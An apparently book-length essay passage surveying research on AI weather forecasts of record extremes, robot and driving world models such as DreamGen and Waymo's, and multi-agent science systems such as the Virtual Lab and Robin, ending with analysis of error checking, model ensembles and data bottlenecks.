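A test covering far more than the Dubai storm was less favourable to AI models. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) covers every case in 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at a particular place broke the record for that month. Heat alone accounted for more than 160,000 cases, although a single heatwave can produce many. AI models were generally better on ordinary weather, but the European forecasting centre's physics-based model was better on the records at nearly all forecast ranges. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by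 which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit.

Many of these local records must have been unremarkable by world standards, so learning from other regions evidently does not always work as well as it did in Dubai. Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models tended to fail on the same events, possibly because they had all trained on ERA5. Averaging their forecasts would therefore help little.

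Learned weather models can have trouble with rare behaviour even in a storm of ordinary strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than conventional models overall, but worse when a typhoon turned abruptly, as Khanun did in 2023.

Other recent results are much better for AI. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models, which predict a range of possible outcomes, on 178 tropical cyclones. The operational models improved on the European centre's own set of forecasts by a larger margin near cyclones than worldwide. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that WeatherNext Cyclones, an AI model also trained on a global database of historical cyclones, gave at least a day more warning than leading operational models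 for storms from 2023 to 2025.

These findings are compatible with FourCastNet's failure, because the newer models had strong cyclones in their training data and most of the storms they forecast presumably resembled earlier ones. The average improvement matters most to a forecaster who needs to warn a coast next week, but an engineer designing a sea wall for the worst storm in 500 years has more reason to care about storms unlike any in the training data.

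### Using physics to supply the missing events

Giving more weight to rare events during training cannot help with events that are missing from the training data. A generative model could produce some, but Sun and colleagues note that nobody has shown such a model producing realistic extremes beyond its own training data. They consider simulating the missing storms with physics-based models and adding them to the training data more promising.

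A physics-based model also produces extreme storms very rarely, and each run is slow. An AI model can help researchers choose which runs to continue. Suppose they start 100 slightly different simulations. After a few simulated days, the AI model quickly estimates which are heading towards an extreme. The researchers stop the least promising runs and replace them with slightly altered copies of the most promising, keeping count of the copies so that they can still calculate how rare the final event is. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines an AI model with a physics-based climate model in this way. If the AI model's estimates are poor, the researchers waste computing time, but the physics-based model still produces the storms.

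Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, search for extremes more directly. They start from a real hurricane and make small changes to the initial weather, using a model to calculate which changes will bring the outcome closer to a chosen target. They turned Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which had moved north over the Atlantic, into a storm with a path like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such a search risks overoptimisation, so it would be sensible to rerun the storm in an independent physics-based model before planning for it.

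An AI model can also learn from physics simulations how to correct another model. *3DTCR* (2026) presents a model trained on detailed simulations of western North Pacific storms to add fine detail to the cyclones in FuXi's coarse forecasts. Without retraining, the model produced plausible structures and stronger winds for two storms near the Americas. Its developers had no equally detailed simulations of those storms for comparison and claim only qualitative evidence that the method transfers.

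Physics extends a model's range only for the quantities that its equations describe. Force balance enabled the TCV controller to handle two plasmas at once, but it could not have predicted tearing. For tearing, the DIII-D team relied on staying close to past shots, and checked afterwards that its experiments had done so. A reactor designer cannot always stay close to past machines, since the purpose may be to find a better one. The designer could still test a surrogate as in the cyclone experiment, by training it without the best existing designs and checking whether it predicts how good they are. If it predicts that they are mediocre, engineers will need the slow simulations, or real tests, for anything better than what they already have.

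## Robots and cars trained on generated experience

Robots are easier to test than tokamaks, because a failed attempt to pick up a cup usually does little harm. But practice on real robots is still slow, partly because somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt. At two minutes for each attempt and reset, Hobson's million attempts would occupy one robot for almost four years. Practice also takes up operators' time, wears down the hardware, and can be dangerous, since robots fail often early in training (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *World-Gymnast*).

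Cars collect experience faster, but the events that matter most are rare. Waymo (2026) reported in *The Waymo World Model* that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. An event that happens once in 100 million miles would have occurred about twice over that distance.

Robots and cars can get extra practice in physics simulators, but engineers have to build every object and scene, and cloth and liquids are hard to model. A world model instead learns from recordings to predict what a robot's or car's cameras would see after a planned movement. Engineers can use it to generate training examples, let a controller practise, or test a finished one.

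### Teaching a robot tasks that nobody demonstrated

*DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a project led from NVIDIA, used generated video to teach a humanoid robot new tasks. The project began with 2,884 recordings of people operating the robot remotely, all of which showed it picking things up and putting them down in a single laboratory.

The researchers first adapted WAN2.1, a model that generates video from a starting picture and a written instruction. It had already been trained on internet video, and further training on the recordings taught it how this robot looks and moves. They trained only a small set of added parameters so that the model would lose less of what it had already learned. They then photographed a scene, wrote an instruction for something the robot had never done, such as watering flowers, and had the model generate videos of the robot doing it.

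A controller has to learn the commands that move a robot arm, but a video of the arm does not contain them. To recover them, the researchers trained an inverse-dynamics model, which takes two frames and predicts the robot's actions between them. It learned from the real recordings, where both the images and the actions were known. It never received the task instruction, so it had to learn only how the robot moves.

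Finally, they trained the robot's controller, GR00T N1, on the generated videos and the actions recovered from them. For each new behaviour in the familiar laboratory, the controller trained on 50 generated examples and no real ones.

| Test on the real robot | Trained on the real recordings | Trained on generated examples |
|---|---|---|
| 14 new behaviours in the familiar laboratory | 11.2% | 43.2% |
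| 13 tasks in new places | 0% | 28.5% |

These percentages include partial credit. A robot that picked up the bottle but poured nothing scored half a point, which explains how a controller trained only to move objects could reach 11.2%. Over ten attempts per task, the score for hitting a keyboard rose from 0% to 90%, while the score for lighting a candle rose only from 10% to 15%. The researchers replayed recovered actions in a simulator and found that most problems came from the videos, not from recovering the actions.

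Where people could collect real demonstrations, these usually helped far more than generated ones. On four difficult tasks, including hammering and folding, the controller scored 37% with 10 to 25 real demonstrations per task. Adding 300 generated examples per task raised this to 46%, but using 100 real demonstrations instead raised it to 69%. The one clear exception was a tic-tac-toe task on a low-cost arm, where training on a few real demonstrations plus generated ones gave 65%, compared with 40% for the full set of real ones.

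A larger comparison used a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. With 720 original demonstrations, the controller succeeded 17.4% of the time. Adding 240,000 generated examples raised this to 23.3%, while training on 2,400 original demonstrations and no generated ones raised it to 32.1%. The extra 1,680 demonstrations therefore helped more than the 240,000 generated examples. Producing the generated examples took 1,500 graphics processors 54 hours, or about 20 minutes of processor time per example.

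### Practice inside a world model

Sharma and colleagues let a controller act inside a world model and learn from the results, whereas DreamGen's controller imitated finished videos. After each attempt of up to 40 steps, GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model that can interpret images, judged whether the robot had completed the task.

The controller made eight attempts from each starting picture, and the training program reinforced those that did better than the group's average. If two of the eight succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46. Each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.46 ≈ 1.6 and each failure about −0.5. If all eight fail, the program discards the group, because no attempt did better than another. A controller therefore needs some skill before it can learn this way.

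The researchers tested the result on real robots through AutoEval, a public platform that runs and scores attempts automatically:

| Task | Imitation of demonstrations only | With practice in a physics simulator | With practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put an eggplant in a sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

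The physics simulator included copies of these test scenes, while practice in the world model did not include these tasks. However, attempts in the simulator were completed so rarely that the researchers had to give partial credit there, so the two kinds of practice differed in more than realism.

Further practice could also make a controller narrower. The researchers trained the controller to close the drawer, starting from a picture of the actual test scene. Its real-world success rate on that task rose from 62% to 100%, but it generally became worse at the other tasks.

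*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports that feedback from a world model similarly raised average success on four other real-robot tasks, from 43.4% to 75.1%. These gains show that training with an imperfect simulation can still work, despite Hobson's worry that learners exploit its flaws. Sharma and colleagues still warn that a controller could rely on "hallucinated physics", and recommend careful safety checks before anyone uses it where mistakes are dangerous.

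### Generated success

The most common flaw in these world models is that they show too many attempts succeeding. *MiraBench* (2026) gives an example from Wan2.2, a later version of DreamGen's video model. The instruction described a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton, but the generated video showed a clean lift. Nothing looked physically wrong, so a check for strange-looking video would have missed the error.

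In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well a world model reproduces the real outcomes of tasks that involve a lot of contact, such as scooping peanuts and opening books. They replayed real actions in a world model trained further on expert demonstrations, and it showed 11 of 20 real failures as successes. After they added the robot's own attempts to the training data, including many failures, it showed only 1 of the 20 as a success. The improved model did slightly worse on real successes, showing 4 of 30 as failures instead of 2.

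In each of the two rounds that followed, the robot made 50 real attempts per type of task, the researchers updated the world model, and the controller made 500 more attempts inside it. A second model picked out the successful ones for training. The controller's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points in total, but only 11.6 points came from the generated attempts. Most of the improvement came from real practice, which also made the generated practice accurate enough to use.

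*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why demonstrations are a poor way to teach a model about failure. If the training data contain only one action for each situation, a model can predict every outcome correctly from the situation alone and ignore the action. For example, if every recording of a gripper closing on a cup ends with the cup in the air, a model that always predicts a rising cup makes no mistakes on this data, even if it has learned nothing about how firm the grip must be. The proof shows that a model could fit the data this way, but not that real models do.

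To fix this, they took successful actions, altered them, for instance by weakening the grip or letting go early, and carried them out to see which ones failed. The world model could then compare different actions from the same starting point. In a simulated test, a model trained with 140 failures made this way separated success from failure much better than one trained with 140 ordinary failures. The gap between average scores for successful and failed actions was 0.124 with the altered actions and 0.014 with the ordinary failures, although the two sets also differed in the kind and timing of the failures.

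Xu and colleagues added 90 failed attempts by a real robot arm with a cup, along with some successful ones, to the model's training data. Three people then judged generated videos of 15 other failed attempts without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, the original model's videos wrongly showed success in 8 of the 15 cases, and the retrained model's videos in none. The evidence covers only one robot and two objects, and the improvement with the cup did not clearly carry over to a cube. The researchers also did not establish that better predictions make a better controller.

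### Does success in the generated world match success in the real one?

A world model can be wrong about some attempts and still be useful for testing a finished controller, because an engineer choosing between two controllers mainly needs to know which is better. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) compared eight versions of a controller for a two-armed robot, using a world model built on the company's video generator Veo, and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The world model ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved.

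The researchers also used image editing to add new objects and backgrounds to the scenes, then built similar scenes in the laboratory. The world model correctly predicted that the robot would have the most trouble with an unfamiliar object to handle, less with a new background, and the least with a stray toy on the table. In another test, for dangerous behaviour, the generated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with scissors still inside when told to shut it. The real robot behaved the same way when the researchers staged these scenes with props. A world model can therefore help find dangerous behaviour without putting people at risk.

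Other studies report very high correlations between generated and real results. Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, found a correlation of 0.989, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six controllers, each tested in 90 matched sessions. But a high correlation does not mean that the predicted success rates are right. If three controllers succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time and a world model predicts 50%, 60% and 70%, the correlation is 1. A company deciding whether the best controller is safe to sell would still be misled, because the predicted success rate is 70% and the real one is 60%.

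The size and direction of the error vary. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were in reality, the opposite of the Veo result. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared an ordinary world model's predictions with results from a physics simulator instead of a real robot. The fitted line was y = 0.919x + 0.087, so a controller with a true success rate of 10% would get a prediction of about 18%, and one at 90% would get about 91%. Weak controllers benefited most because the model completed grasps that should have failed.

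Rankings can also be wrong. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that some world models ranked two controllers in the wrong order when they generated video in only two refinement steps, which saves computing time.

Most of the remaining errors involve contact. The world model in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) imitated the movement of a robot's arm closely but reproduced its effect on objects much less accurately. The Veo model had particular difficulty with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching another. Whether a grip holds depends on force and friction, which a camera cannot measure directly. The Veo tests also lasted only eight seconds each, and small errors have more time to build up in a longer task.

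Good agreement for one set of controllers may not extend to the next. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that a controller may reach unfamiliar situations or exploit a flaw in the world model. The risk is greater when researchers test a controller in the kind of world model it practised in, as Sharma and colleagues did for some of their results. Adding distracting objects, new instructions or more tasks to the practice raised success in these simulated tests from 74% to 78–81%, but Sharma and colleagues did not measure those gains on real robots.

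### Waymo's generated roads

Waymo's world model, announced in February 2026, is adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive environments. According to Waymo, it produces camera images and lidar, the laser measurements that its cars use to judge distance. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, rearrange the road and other traffic, or replay a recorded drive to see what would have happened if the car had acted differently. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with both kinds of sensor data.

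Waymo says most companies in the industry train such simulators only on their own driving data, while Genie 3's broader training lets it create situations that Waymo's fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that this will help it expand to more markets.

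These are all Waymo's own claims, and the announcement supports them with sample videos instead of measurements. It does not include collision rates in generated and real traffic, or any measure of how much the generated practice improved the company's driving software. Outsiders could test the model much as the robot researchers tested theirs. They would start the simulation a few seconds before real incidents that were not in its training data, repeat what the car did and compare the simulated outcomes with the real ones. The test would need to include crashes and near misses, because the largest errors in the robot studies were in failures.

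Driving avoids one weakness of the robot models, since a car should touch only the road. But safe driving depends on how other people react, and on friction when the road is wet or icy. A second sensor also helps less in simulation than on a real car, where lidar can reveal a mistake in what the camera appears to show. When one model generates both the camera and lidar data, the same mistake can appear in both.

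The rarest scenes are the hardest to check. Engineers can compare a generated lane change with thousands of real ones, but they have few recordings of a car meeting an elephant. Even an unrealistic elephant may be useful if it exposes a fault that engineers can then confirm by other means, but passing that test would be much weaker evidence that the car is safe around elephants. Engineers can limit the risk by generating only the sensor data. OmniDreams, a driving model covered in the survey, does this inside a conventional simulator that controls the traffic and physics.

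### The general model behind the data

DreamGen's knowledge of what pouring, ironing and vacuuming look like must have come mainly from WAN2.1's internet video, because the 2,884 recordings contained none of those activities. So although DreamGen resembles a chain of specialists, with one model making videos, another recovering actions and a third controlling the robot, the video model also brought in other people's recordings of the world, in the terms of the information argument. Waymo chose Genie 3 to bring in such recordings too.

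The chain needed this broad knowledge, but the knowledge was of little use until the researchers adapted it to the robot. In one of Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o judged that the original WAN2.1 followed none of the instructions for new behaviours, while an adapted version followed 72% of them. The inverse-dynamics model was also specific to the robot.

WAN2.1 is narrow in the sense that it only generates video and cannot plan an experiment or prove a theorem. In that respect it resembles Drexler's translation service, which does one job using knowledge of nearly everything. But DreamGen still depends on a model with broad knowledge of the world, so it does not help if the purpose of using narrow systems is to avoid building one.

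A narrower world model can be enough for familiar tasks. The one Sharma and colleagues used had 600 million parameters and was trained on a large collection of robot recordings, and practice in it produced the large gains on the eggplant tasks. They acknowledge that it cannot handle a starting image far from its training data. Their system also relied on general models elsewhere. GPT-4o scored the attempts, and the controller was built on a language model. Researchers could measure how much internet video contributes by adapting two video models to the same robot, one trained on internet video and one not, and comparing how well controllers trained in each perform tasks that are absent from the robot's recordings.

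The finished robot does not need to run the video model. Jang and colleagues kept the two separate partly because the best video generators are too slow to run alongside a controller in real time. A company could therefore use a broad model during training and a smaller one in its robots. But when a customer wants the robot to do something new, the company has to generate more examples with the broad model or pay people to demonstrate the task.

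## Language models that direct specialist tools and other models

In DreamGen, a broad video model produced the training data, but people planned the project. In several recent biology projects, a general language model did part of the planning. It chose the steps and called other systems, some as narrow as AlphaFold, to carry them out, while people ran the physical experiments. These combinations include a general system, but we can still learn from them which parts of the work narrow systems take over and what the general model adds.

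### The Virtual Lab

Researchers at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub built a team of AI agents called the Virtual Lab and used it to look for proteins that bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) describes how a person gives the problem to a "principal investigator", a language model instructed to lead the project. This agent then creates specialists to suit the project, in this case an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine learning expert. The specialists are copies of the same language model with different instructions, and another copy acts as a critic.

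The agents chose to design nanobodies, small fragments of antibodies, because models tend to be more reliable on smaller proteins. They also devised a procedure using three existing programs, whose roles James Zou describes in *The Virtual Lab of AI Scientists*. ESM2, a language model trained on protein sequences, selected stable nanobodies. AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold for protein complexes, predicted how each nanobody would fit against the virus's spike protein, and Rosetta estimated how strongly the two would bind. A score combining all three results determined which candidates went into the next round.

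The agents altered four known nanobodies rather than designing proteins from nothing, according to *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary from outside the project by Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026). One of the two most successful designs differed from its original in four amino acids and the other in three. Starting from known nanobodies was a cautious choice that kept the search close to proteins that already worked, where the three programs were less likely to be badly wrong.

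The laboratory made 92 designs. Bacteria produced more than 90% of them as soluble proteins, so the changes had rarely ruined the nanobody. Two designs, about 2%, gained new binding abilities. One bound to the variants JN.1 and KP.3, and the other bound to JN.1, which its original nanobody could not. It is hard to judge this success rate without knowing how many binders a simpler method would have found in the same number of tests. Binding is only a first step towards a treatment, and Kim and colleagues note that nobody had yet established how well the nanobodies neutralise the virus, how long they last in the body or whether they are safe.

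People wrote about 1% of the words in the project's conversations, according to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*. That figure understates their contribution, because people chose the problem, set limits on cost, connected new tools when the agents asked for them and did all the laboratory work. Kim and colleagues write that the quality of the agents' work depends heavily on how people write the agenda for each discussion, and that a single sentence in an agenda can settle the direction of a project.

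### Robin

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, looks for existing drugs that might treat other diseases. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin directs three agents. Crow writes short reviews of scientific papers, Falcon writes longer ones, and Finch writes and runs code to analyse experimental data. Unlike AlphaFold, these specialists each apply a general language model to a restricted job. Nature Asia reports that Robin uses OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

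Given the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible mechanisms, each with a laboratory test. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal was to help a layer of cells behind the retina engulf and clear waste, a process called phagocytosis. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers, proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them in a similar way.

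People tested the five highest-ranked candidates, and Finch's analysis showed that one, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. Robin suggested measuring which genes the drug affected, and the measurements showed a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. Robin also proposed a second set of drugs. People tested ten of these, and the most effective was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

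Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. The estimates differ by a factor of more than four, but both show an increase, so the disagreement does not overturn the choice of drug. Analysts have to choose which cells in a sample to count, and Finch's choices may vary between runs. Robin can run ten analyses and combine them, which reduces the effect of random differences but does not correct a questionable choice that most of the runs share. The measurement was an external check, but, as with A-Lab's X-ray patterns, it could be misinterpreted.

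Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) called the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven" in their announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*. The scientific paper shows a larger human role. People chose the disease and replaced the test material Robin had suggested with fluorescent beads that were easier to get. Robin wrote only outlines of experiments, so people had to turn them into exact procedures. Finch also relied heavily on instructions written by experts.

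The idea behind the first successful drug was already partly in print. Robin's search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in retinal cells, and Robin then proposed this kind of drug for dry macular degeneration. Ghareeb and colleagues illustrate how valuable such connections can be with dabrafenib, a cancer drug that also protects hearing. Biologists understood how it acts by 2010, but discovered this use only ten years later, through a broad screening experiment. A system that reads widely might have suggested it sooner, without any new measurements.

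Robin's results appeared in Nature in May 2026. Rodriques and colleagues say in an updated announcement that the results included tests on retinal cells derived from human tissue. Robin had also proposed KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. Nobody had tried these treatments on patients with the disease, and the researchers acknowledge that the treatments still need preclinical and clinical tests.

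### Co-Scientist and the question of credit

Co-Scientist, a team of agents built on Google's Gemini, appeared in Nature on the same day as Robin. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) summarises its tests in three areas: repurposing drugs to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, finding new drug targets, and explaining how microbes become resistant to treatment. Experiments on cells confirmed the leukaemia result. Co-Scientist is better evidence of breadth than the Virtual Lab's single project because it contributed to three different problems. But all three are in biomedicine, and in each the system mainly proposed hypotheses. The developers of Co-Scientist and Robin stress that scientists should stay involved throughout.

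An AI system's contribution can be hard to separate from that of the people who supply its data. Suppose a research group studies an enzyme for several years and shares its findings with a language model, which then suggests how the enzyme works. The model may have made a useful connection or found a better explanation, but its success would not show that it could have replaced the years of research. To judge the model's contribution, outsiders would need to compare what the group gave it with what it produced.

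### Removing the director or the tools

An ablation measures a component's contribution by removing it and seeing how the results change. For the Virtual Lab, the available comparisons concern how the agents were organised. Kim and colleagues report that groups of agents without specialist roles repeated themselves and often failed to agree on a plan. Zou told Biohub that the critic was "quite essential" and reduced the number of invented claims. These comparisons suggest that a general model benefits from structure, but they don't show how well the general model or the narrow tools would have done without the other.

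Two further tests could show this. In one, a fixed script would run ESM2, AlphaFold-Multimer and Rosetta on the same four nanobodies, without a language model. In the other, the language model would propose the changes without the three tools. A laboratory would then make equal numbers of designs from each method and from the full Virtual Lab. The numbers would have to be large because success is rare. If one method produces binders 2% of the time and another 4%, a laboratory would need about 1,100 designs from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

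The script might do just as well, because the agents had already worked out the procedure. If so, the general model would be needed mainly to write a new script when the kind of problem changes, and narrow systems could handle later searches of the same kind on their own.

Robin would be easier to test. Its code is public, and *put the lab in the loop* notes that Crow and Falcon are free for research. Researchers could compare Robin's ranking of the 30 drugs with a much simpler one, such as a ranking by the number of papers that mention both the drug and the disease, and test the highest-ranked drugs from each list.

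### How errors add up

A project with many steps can fail even if each step is reliable. Suppose a project has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and a failure at any step ruins the result. If the failures are independent, the project's chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

Checking each step can prevent most of this loss. Suppose a check catches 90% of failures and never rejects a correct result, and the system repeats each step until the result passes. Each attempt has a 0.95 chance of producing a correct result and a 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 chance of producing a wrong result that passes, so about 99.5% of the results that pass are correct (0.95/0.955). The chance that all 20 steps are correct rises to 90%, and the project takes only about 21 attempts on average.

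In general, if each of n steps succeeds with probability p and the check catches a share c of failures, the chance of success is

[p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))]^n

| Share of failures the check catches | Chance that all 20 steps are correct |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

These figures assume that steps fail independently and that each new attempt at a step is as likely to succeed as the first. The second assumption is often unrealistic. Suppose the model can never get 5% of steps right. The check rejects most of its wrong answers, but each has a one in ten chance of passing, so one eventually gets through. The chance of success is then 36% again, because the check only delays the failure. A limit on the number of attempts would at least let the system report that it was stuck.

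Dependence between steps can also help. If the same 5% of projects fail at every step and the rest never fail, 95% of projects succeed without any checking.

The check also has to catch the mistakes the model makes, and a second language model may not do this, even if it comes from a different company. Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, compared the wrong answers that 23 language models gave to science questions. DeepSeek-V4 and most of the Qwen3.5 models made very similar errors, although they come from different companies. If one of these models checked another's work, it might well accept the same wrong answer.

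Laboratory tests are more independent, but they are too slow to repeat after every step. The Virtual Lab instead tested 92 designs at the end. If each design has an independent 2% chance of binding, there is an 84% chance that at least one will bind. Testing many designs protects a project against mistakes in individual designs, but a mistake that affects every design, such as choosing the wrong part of the virus to target, could make all 92 fail.

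### When more agents help

Adding agents creates more opportunities for misunderstanding. Imas and colleagues, whose model of firms gives coordination a central role, cite several measurements of this in teams of language models:

- Cemri and colleagues (2025) found that such teams failed on 41% to 87% of tasks in a range of tests. The causes included agents working at cross purposes, information lost when one agent handed work to another, and faulty checking.
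- Kim and colleagues (2025), a different group from the commentators on the Virtual Lab, found that adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones. Without coordination, groups of agents amplified early errors by up to 17.2 times.
- Ord (2026) found that adding agents brought about half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer.

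A single model might have failed on many of the same tasks, so the first result does not show how much harm teamwork did. The other two results include a comparison with a single model, and they suggest that developers should often give one model more time before adding others. Imas and colleagues also report that OpenAI researchers say agents trained together easily fall into working separately instead of dividing up a problem.

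Teams of models do help with some tasks. Marjanović and colleagues note that the largest improvements in the research by Kim and colleagues came from voting among models of mixed ability, although that research combined only models from the same family. Voting requires little coordination because each model can work alone until the end.

A tool like AlphaFold avoids some of these problems because it has a fixed kind of input and output. It doesn't need information about the rest of the project, so less can be lost in a handover. But it also can't point out that the model directing it has asked the wrong question. In the Virtual Lab, only the agents and the people supervising them could do that.

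### Specialist and general language models

Instead of calling a tool like AlphaFold, a director could pass a chemistry question to a language model trained further on chemistry. This only makes sense if the specialist is better at chemistry. Marjanović and colleagues tested this with three 8-billion-parameter models built from the same version of Meta's Llama: a general model, one specialised in physics and one specialised in chemistry. The general model did better in every scientific field, by an especially large margin in physics and chemistry.

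The specialists did answer some questions that the general model got wrong, but these were spread fairly evenly across fields. The physics model, for example, was not especially likely to correctly answer physics questions that the general model had missed. The specialists also did not usually do better in their own fields than a general model of a different design but similar overall ability.

The test included few specialists, and the models answered written science questions without access to tools. Specialists may do better on the tasks they were trained for, and Marjanović and colleagues cite earlier papers in which small specialists beat large general models on such tasks. The result is also weak evidence about AlphaFold, which learned from protein structures and produces something that an ordinary language model cannot. But a developer can't assume that training a language model on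 chemistry makes it an expert in chemistry.

Combining many models did not solve the problem. The researchers formed teams of up to 20 models and tried three ways of getting a single answer: sending each question to the model expected to do best, taking a vote, and having another language model choose an answer. Larger teams nearly always fell further behind their best member. The main exceptions were teams of models from a single family, especially Google's Gemma 4. These teams sometimes did slightly better than their best member.

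Asking one model several times worked better. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the best model scored 29.4% with a single answer. Voting among five answers from the same model raised the best score to 32.2%, and having a judge choose one of the five raised it to 36.5%.

### Why the best possible choice overstates what a team delivers

Researchers often describe a team by its coverage, the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly. This is the score the team would get if it could always recognise the right answer among its members' answers. Coverage can be high even when no member knows any of the answers. If eight people guess at random on questions with four options, at least one will be right about 90% of the time (1 − 0.75^8), but an answer picked at random from the eight will be right only 25% of the time.

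Adding weak models to a team can raise its coverage, the share of questions that at least one member gets right, but lower the team's accuracy. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and two others are each right 30% of the time, independently. At least one is right on 80% of questions. But even if no two models ever give the same wrong answer, a team that votes and breaks ties at random is right on only 50%, compared with 60% for the strongest model alone.

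Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, measured both coverage and the quality of the final answer. They started with several versions of a small language model, such as one trained for mathematics and one for code. Their program created new models by blending the parameters of existing ones and adding small random changes. A larger language model wrote new tasks, making them harder or easier depending on how many of the models could solve them. The program favoured models that did well on these tasks and solved different tasks from the models that outscored them.

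Like Drexler's service for making new services, this process produces specialists without a person designing each one. In one example, a merged model that nobody had trained to specialize in chemistry answered chemistry questions that none of the other seven models could. The program had selected it partly because its abilities complemented those of the others, which may explain why it was more useful to a team than the specialists Marjanović and colleagues tested. The merging mostly recombined skills that the original models already had, and it worked only with models built from the same base model.

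The researchers then selected teams of eight merged models and compared them with a larger model from the same family. In one case, the larger model had 72 billion parameters and each merged model had 7 billion. The table shows the average difference in percentage points across four families.

| Eight merged models compared with | Coverage | One chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary small model, asked eight times | +2.04 | +1.05 |
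| The larger model, asked once | +10.19 | −0.25 |
| GPT-4o, asked once | +2.99 | −7.17 |

The merged models covered many questions that the larger model missed, but this advantage disappeared when the team had to choose one answer. The published average of −0.25 does not match the +0.75 average of the results for the four families, but both are close to zero.

Most of the advantage in coverage came from having eight attempts. The figures imply that eight attempts by the ordinary small model would have beaten the larger model's single attempt by about 8 points. Merging added only about 2 more. A fairer comparison would also give the larger model several attempts, using the same total computation.

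Some of the improvement may also have come from shorter answers. The tests cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, or pieces of text, and often marked longer ones wrong. The merged models had evolved under a limit of 512 tokens. Dai and colleagues found that these models often reached a solution in fewer tokens, which helps on these tests but does not necessarily mean the models know more.

Coverage is a fair measure when somebody can check every answer. If eight models each write a proof in Lean, Lean's kernel can identify any correct one, so the team solves every problem it covers. The same was nearly true of the Virtual Lab. Its director did not have to predict which two of the 92 designs would bind to the new variants, because the laboratory could test them all. A team that can run only one test has to choose which answer to test, and under that condition the eight merged models did no better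 than the single larger one.

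## Whether a general system would need fewer real tests

When real tests are scarce, a combination of narrow systems is a poor substitute only if a general system would achieve more with the same tests. The main reason to expect this is that people learn from so few examples. Hobson thought data efficiency would be people's remaining advantage over machines, but he expected it to end when somebody invented a much more efficient algorithm or stumbled on one while building something routine. He thought the limitation was in present methods rather than the data, and that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learner with unlimited computing power, would become vastly superhuman from Wikipedia alone.

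Commenters disagreed about how efficiently people learn. One argued that evolution had trained humans over millions of years, and that each person only fine-tunes the result. Another doubted that evolution could have passed on much training data, since everything it transmits has to fit in a single cell. A third replied that a good learning algorithm does not have to be complicated.

Their exchange points to two reasons a system might need few tests. It may start with a lot of information about similar problems, or it may learn more from each result. Suppose that one of 1,000 designs works, and a test shows only whether the chosen design is the right one. A system with no information to distinguish the designs needs about 500 tests on average, however well it learns from results. If it can use chemistry to rule out 900 of them beforehand, it needs about 50. A general system has more knowledge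 of this kind, but a surrogate trained on suitable measurements might rule out the same 900.

### Forethought's case for better learning algorithms

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. The last column of the table applies them to a team training a plasma controller.

| Shortage | What is missing | Forethought's example | Example from fusion |
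|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data of a kind developers already have | More Wikipedia articles | More shots of the usual kind |
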